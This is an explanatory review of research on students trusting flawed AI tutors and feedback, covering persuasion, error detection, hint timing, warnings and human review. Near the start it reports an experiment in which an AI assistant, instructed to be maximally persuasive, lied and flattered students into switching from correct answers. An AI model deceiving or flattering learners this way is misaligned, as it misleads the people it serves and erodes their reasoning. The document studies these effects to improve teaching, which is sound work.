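An AI explanation can be persuasive even when it is wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked undergraduates 30 tricky questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. The students then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant based on GPT-4.5 and answered them again. The researchers had told the assistant which answer to argue for, and warned the students that it might not always be correct.

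In one experiment with 420 students, the assistant was either right on all of the first four questions or wrong on all four. On the fifth, which the student had already answered correctly with an average confidence of 95%, the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Some students had a conversation with the assistant, while others saw only a one-line hint that named an answer without a reason. Half of the students learned the correct answer after each question. The table shows how often students switched to the wrong answer on the fifth question.

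| | Assistant right four times before | Assistant wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, correct answers shown | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, correct answers not shown | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, correct answers shown | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, correct answers not shown | 19% | 16% |

Overall, the AI persuaded 42% of students in conversations and 17% with hints. Arguments evidently made it much more convincing, but fluent writing may not be the only reason. In a conversation, the AI could also answer objections and flatter the student, and flattery was the tactic most closely associated with persuading students.

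Students learned to distrust an assistant that was always wrong, but only if they saw the correct answers. In an earlier experiment, students did not see the correct answers. On the fifth question, which they were unsure about, they switched to the assistant's answer 90% of the time if it had been right on the first four questions and 89% of the time if it had been wrong on all four. When the researchers asked afterwards how often the assistant had been wrong, students' ratings were somewhat higher for the bad assistant (4.0 out of 7) than for the good one (3.0). They seem to have noticed some of its mistakes without becoming more cautious.

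These results probably exaggerate how far students would follow an ordinary tutoring program, because the researchers instructed the assistant to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to lie. The hints also differed from AI hints on coursework, which usually explain what is wrong.

The lack of correct answers is closer to normal coursework, though. A student who gets AI comments on an essay may never see a full list of its errors, and without one she can't learn how many the comments tend to miss. Jones and colleagues also found that trust began high and fell only when students saw that the assistant was wrong. If the same is true of AI feedback, a student may trust it from the first assignment, before she has seen it succeed.

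### Too little knowledge to doubt the AI

Beginners are the students most likely to need AI feedback and the least able to judge it. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built a chatbot for introductory statistics and planted factual errors in its answers. According to Stevens Institute of Technology's *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), the 177 participants were college students and adult learners. They could ask the chatbot for help while solving practice problems and check its answers in an online textbook or with a search engine. Every answer had a button for reporting a problem, and participants earned a small bonus for reporting errors.

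On average, participants had only about a 15% chance of reporting a chatbot error. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for a group whose chatbot made no errors. This comparison doesn't show how participants would have done without a chatbot. Some may have noticed an error and not reported it, but the low scores suggest that many did not notice.

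Some participants checked an answer only if it seemed to conflict with what they already knew. This saves time for an expert, who will usually notice a false statement in her own field, but it works badly for a beginner. Suppose a chatbot says that a few extreme values affect the median more than the mean, when the opposite is true. A student who has just learned both words sees no conflict, so she doesn't look it up. A student who already confuses the two sees her mistake confirmed, and she might even check a correct answer because it contradicts what she believes.

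The rule is even less useful for finding unflagged errors. If a hint leaves out the rounding mistake, nothing in it can conflict with what the student knows about rounding. She would have to notice the mistake in the program herself, and then she would no longer need the rule to find it.

Other participants thought the chatbot knew better than they did, especially when the topic was new to them. Participants who trusted it less reported errors more often. This fits the idea that trust discourages checking, but people who know more about statistics may both trust a faulty chatbot less and find more of its errors.

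The experiments by Jones and colleagues also suggest that knowledge offers some protection. When students felt confident about the first question and knew nothing yet about the assistant's record, the assistant changed their minds 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. On the questions they were least sure about, it was just as persuasive when it was wrong as when it was right.

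In the programming study too, people with more programming experience did better. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so knowing how to use the tool apparently didn't help people judge its code. In five tasks, participants ran a test whose output exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

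Lack of knowledge doesn't explain every missed error. Some participants in the chatbot study could probably have found the right answer in the textbook, but they didn't open it because nothing seemed wrong.

### The effort of checking

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025. About 75% of those who answered a question about checking said they checked AI output at least some of the time, for example by comparing it with other sources online. The survey relied on self-reports and did not test how well people checked.

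In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants went beyond the required check in 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect. In 23 tasks, they made only general checks, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to look over its own code. In 40, they tested something connected with the requirements, and 35 of these attempts produced evidence that could have revealed the defect.

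One program was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the balance wasn't zero. This test is quick to run, but the hard part of checking is often working out what could be wrong, and students are most tempted to leave that part to the AI.

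Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. Some of the extra time may have gone into fixing the defect, so the difference doesn't prove that spending longer helps people find defects. Participants who missed the defect were usually still confident in their solution, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 such tasks.

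How much effort people put into checking also depends on the stakes and on what has just happened. One participant said the tasks seemed unimportant and that they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that one success is enough to make people relax again.

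Students can also see leaving work to the AI as a fair division of labour. In the flight experiment, students who said the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and map tended to miss more of the events it didn't announce (a correlation of 0.44). But they answered these questions after the flights, so some may have been explaining their mistakes in hindsight. Students with the aid reported trying as hard as those without it, which suggests they weren't simply lazy.

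The habit may extend beyond single tasks. Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, surveyed 299 STEM students at five North American universities. Students who trusted AI more also used it more routinely. In the researchers' statistical model, students who scored one standard deviation higher on routine use scored 0.66 standard deviations lower on reflection (which includes monitoring one's own understanding), 0.41 lower on critical thinking and 0.21 lower on the need to understand why something works. Students who were confident with computers or willing to take risks were more prone to this pattern, and prior experience with AI did not protect against it.

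Choudhuri and colleagues suspect a cycle in which using AI weakens students' thinking habits, which then makes them rely on it more. But they surveyed each student only once, so the influence could run the other way. Students who dislike reflecting on their work may use AI more. The researchers also asked students to describe their own habits and never gave them an error to find.

Lack of effort can't be the whole explanation. Participants in the statistics study could use a textbook and a search engine and could earn money for each error they reported, yet they reported few. A larger bonus might have led them to check more, but beginners still would not have known which answers to check.

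### When students notice the errors

Students can be sceptical of AI when someone asks them to judge it. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, showed 38 engineering students four GPT-5.1 solutions, two of them wrong, to multiple-choice problems in mechanics, electricity and magnetism. Students accepted a wrong solution in only 6 of 76 judgements (7.9%). They rejected a correct one more often, in 16 of 76 (21.1%).

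Deutsch and Oca conclude that engineering students do not reliably detect wrong solutions, which is hard to reconcile with a detection rate of 92%. They also found that students who used AI more frequently had lower scores (a correlation of −0.36). But the score counted all four judgements, and 16 of the 22 mistakes were rejections of correct solutions. Frequent users may therefore have been too suspicious rather than too trusting.

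The high detection rate may not carry over to ordinary coursework. All the students surveyed had taken or were taking a course in the subject, and the survey asked them directly whether each solution was correct. A student revising an essay with AI comments isn't asked whether the comments are correct, and her attention is on making the changes. The contrast with the statistics chatbot study may mean that students find more errors when their task is to judge the AI, but the two studies also differed in their participants and problems.

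Wrong feedback can also leave students better off than no feedback. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups and gave each learner 12 mathematics problems. Three groups received AI feedback with errors in none, half or all of the comments, and the fourth received no feedback. The group with no errors and the group with errors in every comment both learned significantly more than the group without feedback. The researchers report no such gain for the group with errors in half the comments.

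Learners whose feedback was always faulty were more confused and spent more time on the problems than those without feedback. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed the errors and thought harder as a result. This is plausible, since learners rated feedback with more errors as less accurate, and those with more prior knowledge were better at recognising faulty feedback. But the experiment didn't test this explanation separately, and the faulty comments may also have contained enough correct information to be useful.

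The result for the group with half-faulty feedback matters more for everyday use, because few teaching tools are wrong every time. A learner has many chances to realise that she can't rely on the feedback when every comment contains an error, but if half the comments are correct, she may have more reason to believe the rest. The study measured learning gains with the same questions before and after the lesson, so the gains provide little evidence of whether learners could solve new problems.

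In the statistics study, participants whose chatbot gave wrong answers scored much lower than those whose chatbot was always right. Steinbach and colleagues compared faulty feedback with no feedback, so the two findings are compatible. Whether students noticed the errors may also explain part of the difference, since few participants in the statistics study reported them. The earlier study of the code-explanation grader also suggests that noticing matters, because students who realised that a wrong answer had been marked right did better on the next version of the problem.

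An incomplete hint is less likely to make a student think harder in this way, because it may contain nothing that puzzles her.

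## Giving the help after the student's own attempt

Students have to search the work themselves to find the errors an AI hint leaves out. If they get the hint before they start, they may never make that search. Teachers and designers can try to prevent this by changing when the feedback appears. The table compares four schedules.

| Schedule | What the student has done when she gets the feedback | What can still go wrong |
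|---|---|---|
| Feedback first | Little or nothing | She looks only where the hint points |
| On demand | Anything from nothing to a full review | She asks too early or too often |
| At moments the system chooses | Worked until the system steps in | The system never steps in for an error it hasn't detected |
| After an independent attempt | Finished a review of her own | She rushes the attempt, or deletes a correct finding that the hint doesn't mention |

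If the student reviewing the chickenpox program gets the hint first and then leaves out the rounding, neither she nor her teacher can tell whether she would have found it alone.

With on-demand help, whether the help comes after the student's own attempt depends on when she clicks. The software can record that she opened the hint after ten minutes, but not whether she spent that time comparing every line with the assignment or looking at her phone.

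A system can also choose when to give help. In *Access Timing As Scaffolding*, Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo trained a program to decide when students may use generative AI. Other tutors might offer a comment when a student seems stuck on the denominator. But a tutor that doesn't recognise the rounding as a mistake won't flag it when she reads past it, and she may take the lack of a comment as approval.

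A student who has first looked for mistakes on her own can compare her list with the AI's. If she found a rounding error that the AI missed, she can see that the hint is incomplete, which she could not have learned from the hint alone. But she may instead conclude that she was wrong and delete her finding, as one student in the hint-writing experiment may have done.

Three chances determine how many unflagged errors she reports in the end:

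- f is the chance that she finds an unflagged error in her first attempt.
- d is the chance that she deletes it after reading the feedback.
- g is the chance that she finds an error on a second look that she missed the first time.

The share of unflagged errors in her final version is f(1 − d) + (1 − f)g.

In the earlier worked example, students found 6 of the 20 unflagged errors without feedback and 2 with it. Students who get feedback after their own attempt might find 5 in that attempt, because they search a little less carefully when they know help is coming. If they then delete 1 and find no more, they report 4, which is twice as many as when the feedback comes first but still fewer than with no feedback. To do better than they would alone, they have to search again after reading the feedback, and delaying it doesn't make them do that.

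### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Few experiments on timing have measured whether people find what the AI leaves out. In the closest one, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 American adults were paid to look at pictures of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour.

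A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements, with reasons. On a quarter of the questions, it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing a low-carbohydrate ingredient instead. Participants could see the ingredient the AI had missed in the picture. This resembles an incomplete hint, but the AI also gave wrong advice, so a participant who followed it made both an omission error and a commission error.

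Some participants worked without AI, and some saw its suggestion at once. Three other designs, meant to make participants think first, required them to either choose an answer before seeing the AI's, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table covers the questions the AI got wrong.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Designs that made people think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
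| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |
| Picked another wrong ingredient | – | 27% | 26% |

People who saw the suggestion at once scored slightly below the 10% or so they would have got by guessing. The questions weren't too hard, since the group without AI did at least as well on them as on the full set. Seeing the suggestion at once therefore lowered people's scores by about 41 percentage points. The three other designs reduced the loss to 22 points, so people still over-relied on the AI a good deal.

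Over all the questions, participants were about as accurate with the designs as when they saw the AI's suggestion at once. They picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with the designs and 56% with the immediate suggestion, compared with 42% without AI. These totals imply that the designs slightly lowered accuracy where the AI was right, from roughly 72% to 67%, since people who think for themselves will sometimes reject good advice.

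Buçinca and colleagues combined the three designs in their main analysis and found no significant differences between them. Their results therefore support making people think before they see the AI's answer, but don't show that having them commit to their own answer first works better than having them wait or click a button.

Participants did best on the questions the AI got wrong when they used the designs they liked and trusted least, which the researchers describe as a trade-off between how well a design works and how acceptable people find it. But the average ratings differed little. On a five-point scale, participants' wish to use the system often averaged 3.62 for the designs that made them think first and 3.78 for those that showed the suggestion at once, a difference that could be due to chance. They did rate the designs that made them think first as significantly more complex. Some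 of the link between trust and performance may also arise because people who distrust an AI are less likely to follow it when it is wrong.

The researchers also compared people who enjoy demanding mental work with those who enjoy it less. They conclude that the designs mostly helped the first group, but this depends on the measure. On the questions the AI got wrong, both groups became much better at picking the right ingredient (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%). Only the first group clearly improved at the full task, which also required choosing the best replacement. In a course, students who enjoy this kind of work less may need more support than a delay before they see the hint.

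### Chess players with a button for the best move

On-demand help was one of the designs that made people think more in the meal experiment, because the alternative was seeing an answer immediately. It made people think less in a chess experiment, where the alternative was working out a move alone.

Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani ran this experiment for their 2025 paper *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning*. According to Glessmer's 2026 blog post *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, the 216 participants belonged to chess clubs and had trained for at least a year. About half were 18 or younger. The participants practised at home on an online platform for 12 weeks and received $10, with bonuses of up to $150.

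The researchers randomly assigned players to two groups, according to their project page, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*. Both groups played against a chess program set to their level. At certain positions, an alert signaled that there was a best move to find but did not name it. After players moved, the platform confirmed that they had found it or showed them the one they had missed, with an explanation. The only difference was that one group also had a button that revealed the best move at any time.

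After the 12 weeks, players with the button had improved their performance by 30%, and players without it by 64%. The difference remained when the researchers retested them weeks later, Knowledge at Wharton reports. Both groups improved more than club players who had not taken part, though the non-participants may have been less keen to begin with.

The experiment mainly compares on-demand help with help at moments the system chose. But players without the button also got the answer only after making a move of their own, so the experiment can't show whether they benefited from the choice of moments or from having to try first. Other evidence suggests that letting a tutor choose the moment isn't enough by itself. A 2026 study by Rai, Chen and colleagues, listed in Stanford SCALE's *Learning*, examined AI support that the tutor or the student could start and found no average effect on computational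 thinking across 90 students.

In INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, Poulidis gives two reasons why the help button did so much harm. First, players used it to avoid the positions they could have learned most from, which were difficult but within their reach. Asking for help with very easy or very hard positions made little difference. Second, players with the button played 24% fewer training games, and many said that using it made them feel they had achieved less. Because players chose when to click, the evidence about particular positions is weaker than the randomised comparison between the groups.

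Players asked for about five moves per game in the first week and 11 by the last. They knew this was bad for them, and one told the researchers, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." Poulidis and his colleagues think players kept asking for moves because the button solved their problem immediately, while the harm to their learning came later. The platform also had a leaderboard that ranked players partly on performance, which may have given them another reason to click. When asked what they would choose for future training, 40% of the players with the button picked an option with no tips, the most popular choice in that group.

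Skill did not protect players from overusing the button. Among players who had spent more hours a week on chess before the experiment, a sign of motivation the researchers used, learning suffered less than it did for others, but they still learned less than similar players without the button. A teacher can't assume that able or keen students will use on-demand help well, even if she warns them about it.

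But the experiment did not test whether players noticed mistakes in the AI's advice. A chess program's moves are nearly always better than a club player's, so following them reduced the players' practice without usually making their play less accurate. In unaided games they had to recognise important positions without an alert, which is a little like searching for unflagged errors, but their results also depended on many other skills.

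Hamsa Bastani suggests limiting the number of requests or making students wait 30 seconds for a hint, but the chess experiment tested neither. A higher price seems to reduce requests. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles asked for help significantly more often when the researchers randomly set a low price for it. Those who asked for help later solved 3.42 items correctly per minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had never asked. This comparison wasn't randomised, so the people who asked may have been worse at the puzzles to begin with.

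### Reading first and asking later

Delaying access to AI doesn't always help students learn. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave 334 university students 25 minutes to study part of an economics textbook. One group had only the text, another could also question a GPT-4 tutor throughout, and a third had to read for 10 minutes before the tutor became available. All the students then took a 25-question multiple-choice test without the book or the tutor and earned money for correct answers.

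Students who had the tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those with only the text. Students who had to read before using the tutor scored 0.13 higher, which could be due to chance, although the researchers had predicted that this group would do best. The two tutor groups differed by about 0.21 standard deviations (p = 0.066), so the true advantage of immediate access could be anything from roughly zero to 0.4.

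Students who waited sent more and longer questions as soon as the tutor became available, and then fewer as time went on. Students with immediate access began slowly and asked more later. Fischer and colleagues think the sudden burst of questions disrupted learning. But students who waited had only 15 minutes with the tutor instead of 25, so they may have done worse because they had less help.

Reading for 10 minutes is also different from attempting a task. Students couldn't take notes, and they had no answer or list of mistakes to compare with what the tutor told them. The tutor's role was to explain a text, and the test measured what students had learned from it. The result is a good reason not to delay every kind of AI help, but it doesn't show how a delay affects students who are looking for errors.

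The students also took the test straight after studying, which may have been too soon to detect some effects. In an experiment with *HelpCoach* (2026), a tool that guides students in asking for AI help, students who used the tool gained 1.9 points on an immediate knowledge test and a comparison group gained 1.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Later, the students who had used the tool had kept their gains, while the comparison group's had declined.

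### Letting students find their own mistakes

Before language models, some computer tutors followed a student's work step by step, and researchers debated how soon the tutor should correct a mistake. Immediate correction keeps a student from going far wrong but gives her less practice in noticing and fixing mistakes, so some researchers favoured delaying the feedback.

In *Fostering the Intelligent Novice*, Mathan and Koedinger argue for focusing on what kind of performance the tutor should encourage, rather than on how long to delay feedback. If the goal is to work like an expert who makes no mistakes, the tutor should correct every wrong step at once. But a capable beginner will make some reasonable mistakes and needs to notice and repair them, so a tutor designed for that goal allows such mistakes and then guides the student through finding and correcting them.

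For example, a student might write a spreadsheet formula that works in its own cell but gives wrong totals when she copies it down the column. A tutor that aims for perfect work would correct the formula before she copied it, while one that aims for a capable beginner would let her copy it and help if she didn't notice the wrong totals. It might ask her to work out one total by hand and then trace the difference back to the formula. She would see what the mistake does and practise checking for it.

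Hiding the hint for ten minutes would not have the same effect, because a student who doesn't know how to check might spend that time rereading the formula. In the chickenpox exercise, a tutor of this kind could accept a review that leaves out the rounding and then ask the student to compare the program's output with the assignment. This only works if the tutor has detected the rounding problem. The tutor can use errors it has detected to teach a student how to check, but she has to apply those checks herself to find the errors it misses.

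### Overconfidence after getting help

Help can also make students overestimate what they can do alone. A student who reads the hint first may think afterwards that she would have spotted the wrong column anyway. If she has already searched the program herself and missed it, she knows she needed the hint.

In *Harder Than You Think*, Fisher and Oppenheimer (2021) examined this kind of overconfidence in eight experiments with 2,440 people recruited online. The tasks tested general knowledge, memory for events and problem solving. People judged their own ability more accurately if the help came after a delay or if they had to actively choose to use it.

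This finding supports deferred help, but also on-demand help, since a student has to choose to open the hint. It concerns how people judge themselves and does not show that they found more errors. A student who judges herself more accurately might practise searching for errors, or she might rely on the AI even more because she knows how much she misses. The chess players understood that the button was bad for their learning and still used it more each week, so self-knowledge alone may not change what students do.

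### Extra time as an explanation

Students who attempt a task before getting help often spend longer on it, as they did in the first week of the hint-writing experiment, and the extra time could account for some of the benefit.

Time may also have mattered in the meal experiment. One design only made people wait 30 seconds, and its results did not differ significantly from those of the design that made them choose an answer first. However, the on-demand design didn't make anyone wait, and its results didn't differ significantly from those of the other two either. People may have benefited from being able to form their own view before they saw the AI's, however long that took.

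Lost practice could explain part of the chess result. If players' gains had been proportional to the number of games they played, 24% fewer games would have reduced a gain of 64% to about 49%. The actual gain was 30%, so on this rough assumption, fewer games would account for only 15 of the 34 percentage points. The other 19 would have to come from what players did during the games. Players were randomly given the button, so the lost practice was itself an effect of having it. A teacher who required a fixed number of games might avoid that part of the harm.

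Fischer and colleagues gave every student the same 25 minutes, and waiting for the tutor did not help. This fits the idea that deferred help works mainly by making students spend longer, but the students who waited also had less time with the tutor, which could also explain the result.

The explanation affects how a teacher should set the task. If students only need more time, they could read the hint first and then search for another ten minutes. But if they need to form their own view of the program before the hint directs their attention, they have to spend those ten minutes searching before they read it.

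## Changing the task and the feedback so that students check

A student who spends ten more minutes on the chickenpox program still needs a reason to compare its last line with the assignment. Teachers and designers can try to give her one by rewording the feedback, changing what she has to do with it, or adding another checker. Many of these remedies make students doubt what the AI wrote, which protects them from false alarms and bad advice. But both comments in the chickenpox hint are true, so doubting them doesn't help her find the rounding mistake. A remedy can reveal an unflagged error only if it gets her to recheck the parts of the program that the hint doesn't mention, or has someone else check them.

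### Warnings and constant doubt

Bo, Kumar and colleagues, in *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, tested warnings on 199 students in an upper-year databases course in Canada in spring 2024. The students answered a difficult question alone and could then revise their answer with help from a tutor based on GPT-4. For some students, the tutor's replies ended with a reminder such as "Remember to double-check your analysis for accuracy."

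The tutor often gave bad advice on this question. After students revised their answers, their average score fell by 0.10 marks out of 1, but their confidence rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale. This is fairly good evidence of over-reliance, since the students had already written better answers before revising.

Students who saw the reminders lost 0.05 marks, compared with 0.14 for those who didn't (p = 0.06). They also made slightly fewer changes to their answers, 1.04 compared with 1.26, though this could easily be chance (p = 0.19). Bo and colleagues conclude that the reminders improved performance, which is more than these results show. They expect any benefit to fade as students get used to the wording. Some students didn't want to do the checking at all, and one asked for a guarantee that the tutor would take the blame for any mistakes.

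In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) made a chatbot express uncertainty in every reply. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. A chatbot that sounds equally unsure about everything doesn't help learners tell its good answers from its bad ones. The researchers conclude that signals of uncertainty need to be more credible, and that learners who stop using the chatbot need another reason to stay engaged.

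General warnings of this kind are unlikely to expose an unflagged error, and the one in Singh and colleagues' course didn't lead most students to report the rounding mistake. A warning might work better if it described what the tool had not checked, for example "These comments cover the calculation but not the formatting rules in the assignment." The student would then know where to look. Designers can write such a line when they know that the model never received the assignment sheet, but not when it had the sheet and overlooked a rule. Neither study tested a warning this specific.

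### Shorter replies and unexplained marks

Li and colleagues also tried a chatbot that wrote shorter replies. Learners detected more of its errors when the errors were logical fallacies, perhaps because a bad argument is easier to see in a short reply. The shorter replies seem to have helped learners read the chatbot's answers more critically, but learners did not consult other resources any more often.

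A shorter hint can also leave out more errors, as may have happened when GPT-4's hints had to be under 100 words. A designer who wants brief feedback would do better to explain each error in fewer words than to mention fewer errors.

Another option is to mark a suspect place without explaining what is wrong. The student then has to work out the problem herself, and the tool can point to errors even when its explanations are too uncertain to show. In the earlier example, a strict filter showed comments on 10 of a class's 20 errors and held back 14 other comments, six of which were right. If the tool showed those 14 as bare marks, it would point students to 16 of the 20 errors, but eight of the marks would be on correct code.

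A mistaken mark probably does less harm than a mistaken comment, since it gives the student no false explanation to believe. But a beginner may change a correct line because it is marked. Marks can flag some errors that would otherwise go unflagged, but they could also draw attention away from the four errors that the model missed completely, as the studies of breast X-ray software suggest.

### Written reasons for accepting a suggestion

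Asking students to explain why they accept AI advice makes them more selective. For *Think Before You Accept* (2026), Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec ran a randomised experiment in a data science course at an American university. Students had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for analysing educational data, and GPT-4.1 then suggested eight revisions to each draft. The researchers had designed four to be sound and four to be flawed. The flawed ones recommended an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, an irrelevant data source, an illogical reading of possible results, and a structure unsuited to a proposal.

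One group of 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion. Another group of 64 also had to write a brief reason each time.

| | Decision only | Decision with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted flawed suggestions | 65% | 41% |
| Accepted sound suggestions | 81% | 86% |
| Accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

The drop in accepted flawed suggestions is large and holds for all four types of flaw. The difference in how many students accepted everything is less certain (p = 0.07). All the students had seen a note that AI content can include mistakes, yet nearly a third of those who didn't have to give reasons accepted the whole list. Deciding on each suggestion separately didn't help by itself either, because another group that could accept everything with one button accepted the whole list about as often (32%).

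The experiment can't show whether the reasons themselves made the difference. Students who had to write them spent longer on their decisions, and being asked for them may have made students suspect that something was wrong with the list. Tao and colleagues point out that students who were merely suspicious would have rejected more of the sound suggestions too, which didn't happen. The acceptance rates are also a poor guide to ordinary use, since half the suggestions were deliberately bad.

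Many of the reasons were weak. Students accepted flawed suggestions with remarks such as "worth adding", and some gave the same reason several times. Others were right to reject a suggestion but gave a poor reason. Of the students who rejected the dubious theory, 24 objected that it contradicted their hypothesis or had nothing to do with it, and 18 of them gave no other reason. Only 14 students said the theory might be false. A student who rejects a theory because it contradicts her hypothesis would also reject a real theory that she ought to discuss.

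The main limitation for unflagged errors is that students only made decisions about items on the AI's list, so they had no reason to write about a problem it left out. A teacher could change this by asking students to explain why each part the AI didn't flag is correct. The student with the chickenpox program would then have to defend the line that rounds the answer, and the natural way to do that is to check what the assignment says about rounding. Tao and colleagues didn't test this. Their results suggest that some students would just write "looks fine", but even if only a minority opened the assignment, those students would find an error that the hint can't show them.

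Such a task would also be tedious for a long essay. Tao and colleagues report that some instructors in Australia already require a log with 50 to 75 words of justification for each piece of AI output. Requiring as much for every paragraph the AI did not comment on would soon produce more writing than the essay itself, so a teacher would have to choose a few passages or ask about one criterion at a time.

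### Reflection around a hint

Students can also reflect on their own work when they ask for help. Choi, Phung and colleagues (2025), in *Reflection-Satisfaction Tradeoff*, tried this in two runs of an online Python course for master's students at the University of Michigan. When students requested a hint from GPT-4, the system showed them a question about their program, which they could leave unanswered.

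In the first trial, 33 students received the question before the hint, after it, or not at all. Those who got the question after the hint answered it on only 18 of 48 occasions, and 11 of those 18 answers were mainly about whether the hint was any good. Students who got the question first answered significantly more often and wrote in more detail about their own code. The study is small, but the difference makes sense, because before the hint arrives students have only their program to write about.

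In the second trial, which had 64 students, all the questions came before the hint. Some students were asked only what the bug might be, while others also had to describe its effect and suggest a fix. The longer question led more students to propose a solution (p = 0.002), but those students rated the hints as helpful less often (p = 0.017). Choi and colleagues see a general conflict between good reflection and satisfaction with AI help. The evidence from the first trial is weaker. Students rated 54% of hints helpful when the question came first and 61% when there was no question, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

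Neither trial found any difference in performance. In the first, students solved the problem on their next submission after 23% of hints when the question came before the hint, 19% when it came after and 22% when there was no question. Students could resubmit until they passed, and nearly all eventually got full marks on most assignments, so the automatic tests would have exposed many of the errors that a hint left out.

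In the second trial, the researchers also gave the model each student's reflection so that the hint would address her concern. This could help with errors the model would otherwise not mention. If a student wrote that she wasn't sure about the rounding, for example, she might get a comment on it. But she would have to suspect the rounding first. If she doubted a correct line instead, the hint might address that line and leave out the real mistake.

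### Exercises with known gaps

A teacher who prepares the feedback in advance can ask students to find what it left out. For example, she could hand out the chickenpox program with the two-item hint and ask, "What did the hint miss?" Students can't answer by agreeing with the AI, so they have to read the program. The hint-writing tasks came close to this, but they asked students to write a useful hint rather than list what GPT-4 had left out.

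When Deutsch and Oca asked students directly whether AI solutions were correct, the students caught most of the wrong ones but also rejected some correct ones. A critique task therefore needs to penalize invented errors as well as credit real ones. Deutsch and Oca's exercise and Tao and colleagues' flawed suggestions both tested whether students could spot something wrong in what the AI had written, which is a different skill from finding what it had left out.

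Teachers can also tell students how many errors remain. A student who gets an ordinary hint can only guess whether the lines it doesn't mention contain a mistake. If the teacher tells her that one mistake is left, she can no longer take the absence of a comment as approval, and she knows that it's worth searching and when to stop.

A student who is told how many errors remain but can't find the last one may invent one to reach the total. If every exercise contains a leftover error, students will learn to expect one, so some exercises should have none. The count also has to come from someone who has listed the errors independently. This is easy for a prepared exercise but not for a student's own essay, where the AI can count only the errors it has detected. If the AI said that no errors remained, it would be giving the kind of false approval the count was meant to prevent.

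### Tutors that wait for a correction

A tutor can keep asking questions until the student fixes a mistake, instead of explaining it. Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, tested this on 400 American adults who were learning to write equations for problems about fences, such as one about a yard with 500 feet of fencing and a ten-foot gap for a gate. After each attempt, participants got either the correct answer, a standard explanation, an explanation of their own error, or a conversation with a tutor based on Gemini 3.5 Flash.

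The tutor led participants to the right equation after 131 of their 206 errors (64%). On harder versions of the practice problems, participants who had used the tutor later scored 9 percentage points (0.24 standard deviations) higher than those who had read explanations. The researchers had predicted no benefit, and the result only just reached significance (p = 0.048). The tutored group showed no advantage on a problem type that the session hadn't taught or on a problem that combined several features. The conversations took nearly twice as long as reading the explanations (13.3 minutes compared with about 7), but participants found them less frustrating.

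These participants corrected errors that the system had already found. The tutor had the right equation for every problem, and a program checked whether each answer was equivalent to it, so hardly any errors went unflagged. A tutor without an answer key may detect far fewer errors.

*Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* gives an idea of how many errors an AI tutor can miss. In this 2026 study, children solved tasks in Scratch, a programming language made of coloured blocks, while talking to a Gemini tutor. The researchers coded 1,170 items from classroom sessions. Of these, 555 contained an error to recognise, and the tutor missed it in 371 (67%). It told one child that the blocks were nested correctly when they weren't. In a smaller pilot, it had missed 8 of 45 (18%). Several items may concern the same mistake, so these figures don't give the share of separate errors that the tutor missed.

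If a tutor makes a student correct every error before she can continue, letting her continue implies that her work is correct. That is useful if the tutor detects errors reliably, but if it misses two thirds of them, it will often give her good reason to believe that work containing a mistake is correct.

### A teaching assistant between the AI and the student

A person can check the AI's comments before they reach the student. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* describes a trial of this with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan. For each rubric item, a system called FeedbackWriter highlighted the relevant sentences in a student's essay, assessed whether the essay met the requirement, and drafted a comment. The comment boxes started empty, so nothing reached the student unless a teaching assistant added it.

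The researchers randomly chose which assistants would use the AI for the first essay and swapped the groups for the second. The AI saved the assistants no time, but they wrote more comments per first draft with it than without it (10.5 compared with 6.6 for the first essay, and 15.1 compared with 7.5 for the second). Their students' revised essays scored about 5 percentage points higher, an effect of 0.50 standard deviations. On a later test of the same economics, the two groups did about equally well.

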